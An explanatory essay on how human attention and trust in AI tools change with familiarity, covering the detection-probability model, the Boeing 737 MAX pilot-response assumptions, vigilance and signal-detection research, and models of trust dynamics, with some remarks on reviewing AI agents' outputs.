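# Human attention and trust in risk assessments of AI tools, and how they change as the tools become familiar

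## What a risk assessment assumes about the person checking an AI tool

A risk assessment is a written account of what can go wrong with a system, how often that is likely to happen, how much harm would follow and which safeguards are in place. For AI tools, one of those safeguards is often a person. A radiologist looks at a scan that software has already read, or a programmer approves a command before an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files) carries it out. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Whoever writes the assessment has to state or assume something about that person, such as that the radiologist will spot the tumour the software missed, or that the programmer reads the command before approving it. A human factors assumption is a claim like these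 about what people will notice, decide or do, and how fast.

Assumptions about the person checking an AI tool are easy to write and hard to test. They can go out of date even if the tool doesn't change, because a reviewer who has approved four thousand correct suggestions may read the next one less carefully than she read the first ten.

### The human check, step by step

A human check is a step at which the assessment counts on a person to catch and stop an error of the tool. For that to happen, the person has to look at the faulty output at all. Having looked, they have to recognise that it is wrong, and having recognised it they have to act before the damage is done. Let L be the probability that the person looks at a given error, R the probability that they recognise it once they have looked, and A the probability that they act in time once they have recognised it. The detection probability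 D, the chance that the human check stops a given error, is then

D = L × R × A

Each factor is conditional on the step before it, so the multiplication holds even if the steps influence one another. If the tool makes N errors, the expected number that get through is

N × (1 − D)

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the assessment accounts for all safeguards, including the human check. When a person is the last safeguard, the residual risk consists of the errors that person misses, each weighted by the harm it does.

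In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI tool to draft 10,000 letters a month, and 200 of them contain a wrong amount. A clerk opens 90% of the faulty letters, recognises the error in 80% of those she opens, and stops 95% of the letters she recognises as wrong. D is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, so about 63 wrong letters reach customers. Nearly a third of the errors get through even though each of the three percentages is high. Half a year later, the clerk opens only half of the faulty letters, so D falls to 0.38 and 124 wrong letters go out. If the vendor then halves the tool's errors to 100 a month, 62 wrong letters go out, about as many as at the start.

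Keeping the factors separate is useful because they fail for different reasons. Whether the person looks depends on their time, their workload and what they expect to find. Whether they recognise an error depends on their knowledge and on whether the error is visible. Whether they act in time depends on how quickly the harm occurs. A letter can sit in an outbox until the afternoon, but a database may be deleted before anyone has finished reading the log. A single figure for "human review" hides which factor is weak. It may also hide large differences between errors. A garbled sentence is much easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong policy number, so a detection probability measured mostly on garbled sentences will overstate how reliable the check is.

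An approval prompt is a request by an AI agent for permission before it takes an action. If the user clicks "yes" without reading the prompt, L is zero for that action, but the system's log still records an approval. The record is evidence that a person was present, but separate evidence is needed to show that the person looked.

### Trust, reliance and the ways a check weakens

*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the tool will do its job. A translator trusts her translation software if she believes it translates German contracts well. *Reliance* is a behaviour, acting on the tool's output or leaving it to run. The translator relies on the software when she sends off a translated contract without comparing it with the original. People can have either without the other. A translator who distrusts the software may still send its version because the client wants it by noon, and one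 who trusts it may check every line because her agency insists. A questionnaire about trust therefore gives only indirect evidence about detection probability, which depends on what people do.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the tool is in the case at hand. Someone who uses an AI tool to write up meetings has calibrated trust if he accepts its account of ordinary conversation but checks surnames and sums of money against the recording, because he knows the tool makes mistakes with them. The definition refers to the case at hand because a tool that is excellent on average can still deserve very little trust on surnames.

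*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A shopkeeper who used to compare every invoice that an AI tool read with the paper copy now compares one in fifty, although the tool still misreads a total every week. Checking less is not always complacency; one in fifty may be plenty for a tool that handles trivial matters and almost never errs. *Automation bias* means following a tool's advice although other available information contradicts it. A traveller holding a ticket printed with a 9:10 departure asks an AI assistant when his train leaves, gets the answer 9:40, and walks to the station at 9:30. In the model above, complacency mainly lowers L, while automation bias lowers R, because the evidence was in plain view and the person did not use it.

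*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. A programmer reads the first few approval prompts from a coding agent carefully, but by the hundredth she reaches for the key before she has read the text. Unlike complacency, habituation does not require her to have formed any opinion about the agent. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they monitor for them, as when a moderator reviewing posts that an AI filter has passed finds fewer of the bad ones in his second hour than in his first.

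These changes run on three time scales. Within a session, attention may decline over minutes or hours. Over months, people learn what the tool is like, settle into a habit of checking or not checking, and perhaps lose practice at the task itself. Over years, managers allot less time for review, newcomers learn the job with the tool already in place, and rules about who is responsible for mistakes change. A measurement on one scale is a poor guide to the others. A company that tests a tool for an afternoon with people who have never seen it measures the first-day value of L, which is probably the highest L will ever be.

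### The Boeing 737 MAX: a written assumption about pilots

Many of aviation's human factors assumptions are written down, so they can be compared with what pilots do in the cockpit. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in both inquiries and reviewed the design's safety assessment. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares that assessment with the preliminary flight data.

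The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal tail surface, or stabilizer, to bring the nose down. As first delivered, MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of the two sensors measuring the aircraft's angle to the air read above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the high reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

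Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS acted without cause. The answer governed how strict the requirements on the equipment would be, because US certification ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, explains the scheme in a circular that it has revised since the MAX was designed. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* keeps the class names that Boeing used:

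| Class of failure | Effect on the crew | Highest permitted frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work, or less efficient work | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that nobody can rely on the crew to do its tasks accurately or completely | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Death or incapacitation | about 1 in 1 billion |

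The pilots' response can decide which row a failure belongs in. If they deal with it promptly, handling it takes some effort and the failure counts as major. If they do not, the same failure may destroy the aircraft, which puts it in the bottom row, where the maximum allowed frequency is ten thousand times lower and no single failure is allowed to cause the outcome. Boeing classed unwanted MCAS action in normal flight as major. Its assumption about how pilots would respond was therefore part of the severity class and not an explicit detection probability, but the effect was much like setting D close to 1.

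Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions about pilots for all its models. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded input and could counter it by moving the controls in the ordinary way, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. These assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, since the agency's flight test guide of the time also assumed "immediate action" by the pilot.

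Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a bad sensor reading, so the test left out the other effects a bad reading would have in the cockpit.

*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a review of the official inquiries by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry body, traces the usual figure for an "immediate" pilot response to instructions for test flights. Those instructions allow a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, one second to recognise a malfunction and one to three seconds to react. An airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect a fault. Yet the Joint Authorities Technical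 Review, a 2019 examination of how the FAA had certified the MAX's flight controls, observed that manufacturers seemed to have turned the test-flight figures into a design assumption that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. The reviewers found no studies that supported this assumption. They did find FAA studies in which private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction, and a NASA study in which working airline pilots needed substantially longer than the guidance allows even when they expected the event.

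On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of an approaching stall, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from those on the other side. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected, and MCAS acted again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the final few inputs. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, and the crew received a general caution alert in addition to the other warnings. They discussed the switches that cut off the automatic trim and apparently used them after the second MCAS input. By then the aircraft was out of balance, so they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the pilots briefly moved the trim again, which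 suggests that the switches were back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight with the same sensor fault and landed safely. They too countered several inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down. They cut off the automatic trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off for good. Only one of the two crews stopped the problem, so a single assumed response described neither of them well.

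These pilots were already looking, with their hands on the controls and their eyes on the instruments. The delay came in the other two steps, recognising which of several alarms mattered and acting before the aircraft was hard to recover. This is a reading of preliminary data, and the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said when announcing its report that it did not analyse the pilots' actions (NTSB, 2019). The case is evidence about surprise and competing alerts rather than familiarity, since nothing in the flight data suggests that these crews had grown used to MCAS and stopped checking it. It is relevant to AI tools because a manufacturer and a regulator both accepted an assumption about human behaviour that nobody had tested under the conditions in which it had to hold.

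The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers who assume a prompt and correct response to a fault should consider every alert that might accompany it, for the MAX and other airliners. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop robust methods for validating such assumptions and then write those methods into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

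### What US law now requires of such an assumption

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its provision on response time is now in section 44743 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Pilot training requirements*. Subsection (b) bars the FAA from issuing a new or amended type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design, for a large airliner or its cargo version unless the applicant has shown that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots need to respond to abnormal conditions. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method of validation, and must account for what human factors experts generally accept. If the same wording applied to an AI tool, the claim "a developer reviews each change" would need a measurement to support it.

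The duty applies only from the day after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review of these assumptions. The Act, whose text GAMA reprints, calls for only those regulations that the head of the FAA judges necessary. On a plain reading, the duty could have no effect for as long as the agency issues none.

The FAA has changed its practice in the meantime. In late 2021 it began including airline pilots of varying experience in the evaluations that help set training requirements, and according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* it has also widened its scrutiny of manufacturers' assumptions, including those about response times. The 2024 circular on system safety tells applicants to consider the alerts a crew will receive, the action it must take and its ability to detect the fault. *Control Systems—General* (AC 25.671-1), a circular the FAA issued on the same day in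 August 2024, includes a table of reaction times for different flight conditions. It describes one acceptable way of complying with the rules on flight controls, so it is not the regulation that would trigger subsection (b).

Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA planned to issue revised guidance by the end of 2025 on determining pilot reaction times, but it is uncertain whether it did. The agency also had little data on which to base such guidance. A US Department of Transportation review, summarised in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, found that the FAA lacked measurable data on human factors, such as how pilots react when something goes wrong. Industry has meanwhile addressed which pilots to test in GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025).

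The FAA approved the 737 MAX 7 in August 2026 and listed human factors and crew alerting among the areas it had worked on or reviewed directly (FAA, 2026). It certified the larger MAX 10 on 20 October, the first commercial aircraft to be certified under the Act's full requirements, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). The public accounts of both approvals describe better sensors, software or alerts, but give no figure for how long a pilot takes to respond.

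Even in full force, subsection (b) would apply only when the FAA issues a certificate. It does not require a second measurement years later, when the pilots, their training and their habits may have changed. However, the Act did direct its expert reviewers to examine how the FAA and manufacturers adjust a safety assessment after its assumptions have changed.

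## Why sustained monitoring is tiring, and how attention falls within a session

The pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft faced several alarms at once, but people who check an AI tool are more likely to face hours in which nothing goes wrong, and then one error that looks much like everything before it. Psychologists call this kind of watching vigilance, or sustained attention, and have studied it since the Second World War. British aircrews at that time used radar to hunt German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try, they missed more of the blips that indicated submarines the longer they watched the screen.

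### Mackworth's clock test

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His test, published in 1948, reduced the job to watching a pointer on a blank white face. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer moved the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step, and volunteers had to report the skips. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

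Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter from the early 1990s. Volunteers who took the break recovered fully. Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting lowered their overall performance, but when the call came after an hour, with a message to try harder, detection rose sharply. It isn't clear whether the encouragement or the interruption caused the rise. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, attribute the rise to the interruption and note that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

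Most of the loss of attention comes early in a session. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, made the results of 37 studies comparable and found that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small, rapid and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. In a later analysis, cited in the National Research Council chapter, he found that at least half of the final loss occurred in the first 15 minutes.

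Teichner harshly criticized the data. Experimenters gave volunteers very little practice, rarely established how many signals a fresh observer would catch, and averaged results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period when performance changed fastest. A daily average for people checking an AI tool would likewise hide the difference between their performance when fresh and when tired.

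### Pace, rarity and surprise

In a vigilance task, the watcher also has to inspect and dismiss all the ordinary events, such as the regular steps of the pointer or the correct sentences in a draft. The faster these events arrive, the more signals people miss and the steeper the decline tends to be. This happens even when the proportion of signals stays constant, so rarer signals don't fully explain it. Irregular timing also worsens performance, apparently because people can no longer rest between events.

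A change of pace can impair detection more than a steady fast pace does. In a study by Krulewitz and colleagues (1975), described in the National Research Council chapter, people who were switched from a slow stream to a fast one partway through a session then detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast pace from the start. A reviewer may be in much the same position when an AI agent produces little all morning and then two hundred file changes after lunch.

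People also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the proportion of signals from 2% to 36% and found that both correct detections and false reports rose with it. The expectations people form this way persist. In several studies, volunteers who had practised with frequent signals later did better than those who had practised with rare ones, whichever rate they then faced. Detection still declines over time when signals are more frequent, as it did in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, where 56 people watched streams in which 10%, 15% or 20% of the images were targets.

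### Three ways to miss half the errors

A person may miss a signal because they have trouble telling it from noise or because they are reluctant to report it, and a count of misses cannot distinguish the two. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, measures them separately.

Suppose that each item gives the checker some impression of wrongness, which varies from item to item. For correct items the impressions form a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and for errors they form a bell curve of the same width centred on +d′/2. The distance between the centres, d′ ("d-prime"), is the checker's sensitivity. The checker reports an error whenever the impression exceeds a threshold c, the criterion, so a high c means reluctance to say "signal". With the standard deviation of each curve as the unit, and Φ(x) as the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x,

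hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The hit rate is the share of errors that the checker reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the checker reports as errors. In one example, a reviewer starts with d′ = 2 and c = 0 and reports 84% of errors, but an hour later she reports only 50%. The table shows three ways this could happen, with counts for a batch of 1,000 items that contains 20 errors.

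| State of the reviewer | d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 17 | 155 |
| More reluctant to report | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% | 10 | 22 |
| Less able to tell | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 10 | 155 |
| Not attending about 40% of the time | 2 while attending | 0 while attending | 50% | 9% | 10 | 92 |

A reviewer who has become reluctant to flag items can still tell good ones from bad as well as before. She needs a reason to flag them at a lower level of doubt, such as a more accurate idea of how often the tool is wrong or an assurance that nobody will blame her for a false alarm. If her sensitivity has dropped, such encouragement will mostly produce more false alarms. An easier comparison, a slower pace or a rest would help instead.

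The last row needs a different remedy, because no change to the items helps while the reviewer's attention is elsewhere. Putting its two percentages into the formulas would give d′ ≈ 1.3 and c ≈ 0.66, which would wrongly suggest that she had become both less able and more reluctant. Klein and Feltmate warn of this confusion. In the model of detection probability, D = L × R × A, lapses of attention lower L, the chance of looking, while lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion lower R, the chance of recognising what one has looked at.

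### Which of the three changes

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether sensitivity falls during a watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that time on watch made people more cautious but did not change their sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that sensitivity fell. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile these findings. In his experiments, people became more cautious in every condition, but sensitivity fell only when events came fast and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. His explanation held until See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, including in slow tasks.

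Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) then argued that many of these falls in sensitivity were illusions. Suppose, for example, that an observer's criterion rises by 1 in an easy task with d′ = 4. Hits fall from 84% to 50%, as before, but false alarms go from about 1 in 740 ordinary events to about 1 in 30,000. In a session with 200 ordinary events, the experimenter will probably see no false alarms before or after the change. Hits have fallen and false alarms apparently haven't, which looks like a loss of sensitivity even though sensitivity never changed.

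To test the idea, they asked people to report words for four-legged animals and mixed in tempting wrong answers (lures) that named creatures without four legs. The lures drew enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers analysed only targets and lures, they found that people had grown more cautious, and no loss of sensitivity remained. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it left out large parts of the literature.

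More recent studies vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength. Lapses show up on this curve because people miss even unmistakable signals during a lapse. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani found evidence of changes in bias, sensitivity and lapses among 99 young adults. Other researchers applied the method to a much larger set of existing data and found that lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), McCarley's own group reported changes in bias, lapses and guessing but none in sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different task in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026), so far presented as a conference poster.

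For simple visual tasks, current evidence suggests that people miss more signals as a session goes on more likely because they grow cautious about reporting them and their attention lapses than because their perception fails. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out losses of sensitivity in all tasks. Such losses remain most plausible in fast tasks that rely on memory. Reviewing AI output can be this kind of task, as when someone checks a long summary against a source document that is no longer on the screen.

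### The low-prevalence effect

People can miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how often targets occur rather than how long the person has been looking. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues traced it to a shift in criterion, meaning that people who seldom find a target need stronger evidence before they report one.

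The effect undermines a common way of testing a human check, in which the tester gives reviewers a set of outputs, half of which contain an error. If a tool made 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and Wolfe's percentages applied to its reviewers, they would miss 30 errors in real use, but the half-and-half test would lead the tester to expect only 7. The exact figures can't be assumed to hold for text or code, but the test would clearly still underestimate how many errors reviewers miss. The effect also means that making a tool more accurate can weaken the check on it, even if users' beliefs about its reliability don't change.

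### Why people fade

Mackworth's volunteers got worse at their task even though it never got harder. The oldest explanation still in wide use is that watching continuously uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the person can restore it.

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) cites ultrasound studies that linked changes in blood flow in the brain to falling performance. It also cites reports from volunteers who felt less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task was harder. The National Research Council chapter describes an older study in which stress hormones rose during a three-hour watch, and another in which self-rated fatigue climbed by 120% in 40 minutes. Volunteers typically rate vigilance tasks as more mentally demanding than mental arithmetic. Lack of sleep makes the decline in performance worse,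 as one would expect if people started with a smaller supply of attention.

Much of this evidence shows that monitoring is hard work, but not that it depletes a resource. Mackworth's telephone call is difficult for the resource theory to explain, because a short message should not restore a depleted resource. Helton and Russell (2015) defend a narrower version of the theory, in which the resource consists of specific executive processes rather than general willpower, so doubts about whether willpower runs out don't count directly against it. The resource is still difficult to measure separately from the performance it is supposed to explain.

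Other researchers argue instead that vigilance tasks demand too little, so people get bored, respond automatically and let their minds wander. Schwartzman and colleagues did find that mind-wandering increases as performance falls, even over short periods (in a study introduced by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, in *Advances in vigilance research*). But mind-wandering could just as easily result from the decline as cause it. As Grier and colleagues (2003) argued, the idea that the tasks are undemanding also fits badly with the workload and stress ratings. If too little demand were the whole problem, harder tasks should hold attention better, but often they don't. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which accuracy fell more over time when the task made heavier use of working memory.

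Kurzban and colleagues (2013) attributed the decline in attention to a continual comparison between the task and its alternatives, rather than to a depleted resource. Attention given to the screen is unavailable for anything else a person could be thinking about, and the sense of effort reflects the value of those alternatives. As the watch goes on without reward, attention shifts to them. This opportunity-cost account predicts that raising the value of the task should slow the decline. Two of the studies that Lupiáñez and colleagues introduce, by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues, support this prediction. Greater motivation or interest reduced the growth of mind-wandering and media multitasking over time, and performance fell less.

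In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed another mechanism: the total amount of attention stays the same during a watch, but the person's control over it weakens, so more and more of it shifts to their own thoughts. This theory fits the rising lapse rates well. It also fits the motivation results, because a motivated person may exert more control, but that makes it hard to tell apart from the opportunity-cost account. The motivation results don't refute depletion either, since motivation reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

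Klein and Feltmate do not expect any single theory to explain the decline in attention, and Lupiáñez and colleagues largely agree. The differences between the theories still affect what a manager should try. If attention falls because mental resources run out, only rest or a lighter load will help. If it falls because people are weighing the task against more attractive thoughts, a reviewer who occasionally finds an error, and hears that it mattered, should stay attentive longer than one who never does.

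### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

Teichner complained in 1972 that the decline was "more presumed than established", and there is still reason to doubt that it carries over neatly to ordinary work, since few jobs consist of watching a single pointer. When Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, the decline was slight or absent. Jerison had found that performance with three displays fell from the first signal onward, so complexity can either lessen the decline or worsen it. Practice also matters. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until detecting the target had become automatic, and their detection then held steady throughout the session.

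The objection is strongest for tasks that involve judgement. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes*, a study of a cognitive monitoring task, lapses became more frequent over time, but people's internal judgements also became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, and their effect on responses was modest. Checking an AI tool's reasoning or figures is probably more like that task than like watching for a skipped step.

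The research began because radar crews were failing in the field, even though their lives were at risk. Johnson and McMenemy (1989) put US soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty, in a foxhole with a rifle simulator, and the soldiers took longer to spot targets as time passed. The researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less.

A risk assessment for an AI tool shouldn't treat Mackworth's 10 percent as a constant. It also shouldn't assume that people are monitoring well because their performance stays steady. In Adams's experiments, performance hardly declined, but people missed a good many signals throughout.

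### Breaks, rotation and planted errors

Breaks are the best-supported remedy. A half-hour rest completely restored Mackworth's volunteers. In an experiment Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Most of the loss occurs in the first half hour, so a break after two hours is too late to prevent most of it.

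Proposals for supervising AI agents often recommend rotation, in which people move between tasks before they tire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI help, and training them to notice when their attention flags. The effects of these suggestions have not yet been measured. In one laboratory study, Gluckman (1990) moved volunteers from two simultaneous monitoring tasks to one, and immediately afterwards they did worse than people who had done the single task throughout. This suggests that the task people rotate from matters, because a reviewer who arrives from a demanding job may do worse at first.

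Redesigning the display can raise sensitivity directly. Signals that are stronger or stay visible longer are easier to catch, and people cope better with a fast pace when they can see the standard they are comparing against. An AI tool might show the original invoice next to the extracted figures, or highlight the lines of code that an agent changed.

Adding a second checker helps less in experiments than simple calculation suggests. Two people who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but that figure is only an upper limit until someone has measured the pair. Some studies found that teams detect more than individuals, but others found no advantage, and in at least one the team did worse than people working alone. Klinger (1969) found that a companion improved a monitor's performance only when the companion could see how well the monitor was doing.

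Feedback is one of the remedies that work in the laboratory. It helped in Mackworth's experiments, and again in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), where the benefit depended partly on the person's cognitive ability. Feedback is harder to give in real work, because nobody can tell a reviewer about errors that nobody noticed.

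Airport security works around this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they caught them. A manager can do the same for an AI tool by planting known errors among the real outputs. If a tool makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and the manager adds 40 faulty ones, the share of errors rises from 1% to almost 5%. The reviewer finds errors more often and gets feedback on each planted one, and the manager gets a record of how many she caught.

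The laboratory evidence for planting errors is encouraging but indirect. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the criterion shift that rare targets cause. Most failed, but short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better criterion when targets were rare and feedback was absent. This is similar to planting errors, except that the targets come in bursts instead of being scattered through the work.

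Planting errors has drawbacks. It mainly lowers the reviewer's criterion for flagging an error, so the reviewer will also raise more false alarms. In the earlier example, bringing c back from 1 to 0 catches 7 more errors per 1,000 items and adds 133 false alarms, each of which takes someone's time. The manager also needs a dependable way to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss before they reach a customer or a live database. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the tool makes. If the manager plants misspelled names but the tool's real errors are plausible but wrong dosages, the reviewers will get better at catching misspellings instead of wrong dosages.

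## How trust grows, falls and settles with experience

A break restores a reviewer's attention but doesn't change her opinion of the tool. She formed that opinion over weeks of seeing the tool get things right and occasionally wrong, and it influences how closely she checks the next output. A risk assessment that used predicted changes in trust to estimate changes in the human check would need a sound measure of trust and a close link between trust and checking, but that link has turned out to be weak.

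### Ratings and behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust by asking for a rating. Some use a single statement, such as "I can trust the automated system", with a slider from disagree to agree. Others use a dozen or more statements about whether the tool is reliable, predictable and easy to understand. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review by Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), also lists measures of behaviour, such as how often people follow the tool's advice or how much they supervise it. It also includes bodily signals such as skin conductance, which tends to fall as trust rises.

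A single rating at the end of an experiment doesn't show how trust changed along the way. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) illustrates how two people can give the same rating at the same moment although their trust has been changing in different ways. Researchers can solve this in a laboratory by asking for a rating after every output, but a busy operator can't keep stopping to give one. Behaviour is easier to record continuously, but using it to measure trust assumes that people who trust a tool more also check it less, and a risk assessor needs to find out whether that is true.

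Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust and reliance as separate steps in a sequence. Beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, users' confidence in their own skill and the effort of using the automation also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

The gap between trust and reliance is large in practice. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so more trusting users did not necessarily depend more on the automation. In experiments that varied reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence as the tool became more reliable. A company that surveys its reviewers' trust may therefore learn little about which of them check least. It may also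 overestimate how much their checking changed after an upgrade.

### Where trust comes from

In the 1980s Bonnie Muir adapted theories of trust between people to machines. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, summarise the stages those theories describe. A user first learns to predict what the system will do, then comes to regard it as competent, and may finally have faith in it. Faith matters when the system is more capable than the user and she can no longer judge its work. A paralegal might learn which clauses a contract tool highlights, find over some months that it rarely misses one, and then use it on a contract in a field of law she doesn't know. She is then unlikely to recognise an error, however carefully she reads.

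Much of the early experimental work used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which volunteers could run by hand or leave to automatic control. John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) modelled trust in such a system as a time series. In their model, as Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe it, present trust depends on trust a moment earlier, on how well the task is going and on whether the automation has failed. A simplified version is

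trust now = a × trust before + b × performance − c × failure

where failure is 1 if the automation has just failed and 0 otherwise, and a, b and c are constants estimated from data. If a is close to 1, trust changes slowly. If a is close to 0, people judge the system almost entirely on its latest result. Because the rule is linear, a failure subtracts the same amount whether it is the user's first or hundredth experience of the system.

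The plant's operators tended to work by hand when they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, but they used an unreliable system when they could no longer manage without it. Trust alone therefore did not explain their behaviour. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the balance between self-confidence and trust may differ in safety-critical work, where people have long training and the automation rarely breaks down.

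Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two ways a user's trust in a tool can match or fail to match what it can do. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with the tool's capability, so a user whose trust rating barely moves when accuracy drops from 99% to 80% has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how far trust is tied to particular functions instead of the whole tool. Specificity is especially valuable for human checks because people then know where to look.

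Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) divided trust into three layers according to its source, as explained in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a study of tools for power grid operators. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, *situational* trust depends on current circumstances, and *learned* trust comes from past and current experience with the system. A new employee who has never used the company's AI tool has mostly the first two. Public surveys about AI also mostly measure general attitudes, so they are a poor substitute for data from people who have used a particular tool for a year.

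### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang wanted a model that matched three findings from earlier experiments. Trust now depends on trust a moment ago, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it settles down with repeated use. They described trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve confined to values between 0 and 1, and took its average as the predicted rating. After s successes and f failures,

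trust = (α + w₁s) / (α + β + w₁s + w₂f)

The numbers α and β represent the person's attitude before the first use. If α is large relative to β, the person starts with a favourable attitude, and if both are large, experience changes that attitude slowly. The weight w₁ sets how much one success counts, and w₂ sets how much one failure counts.

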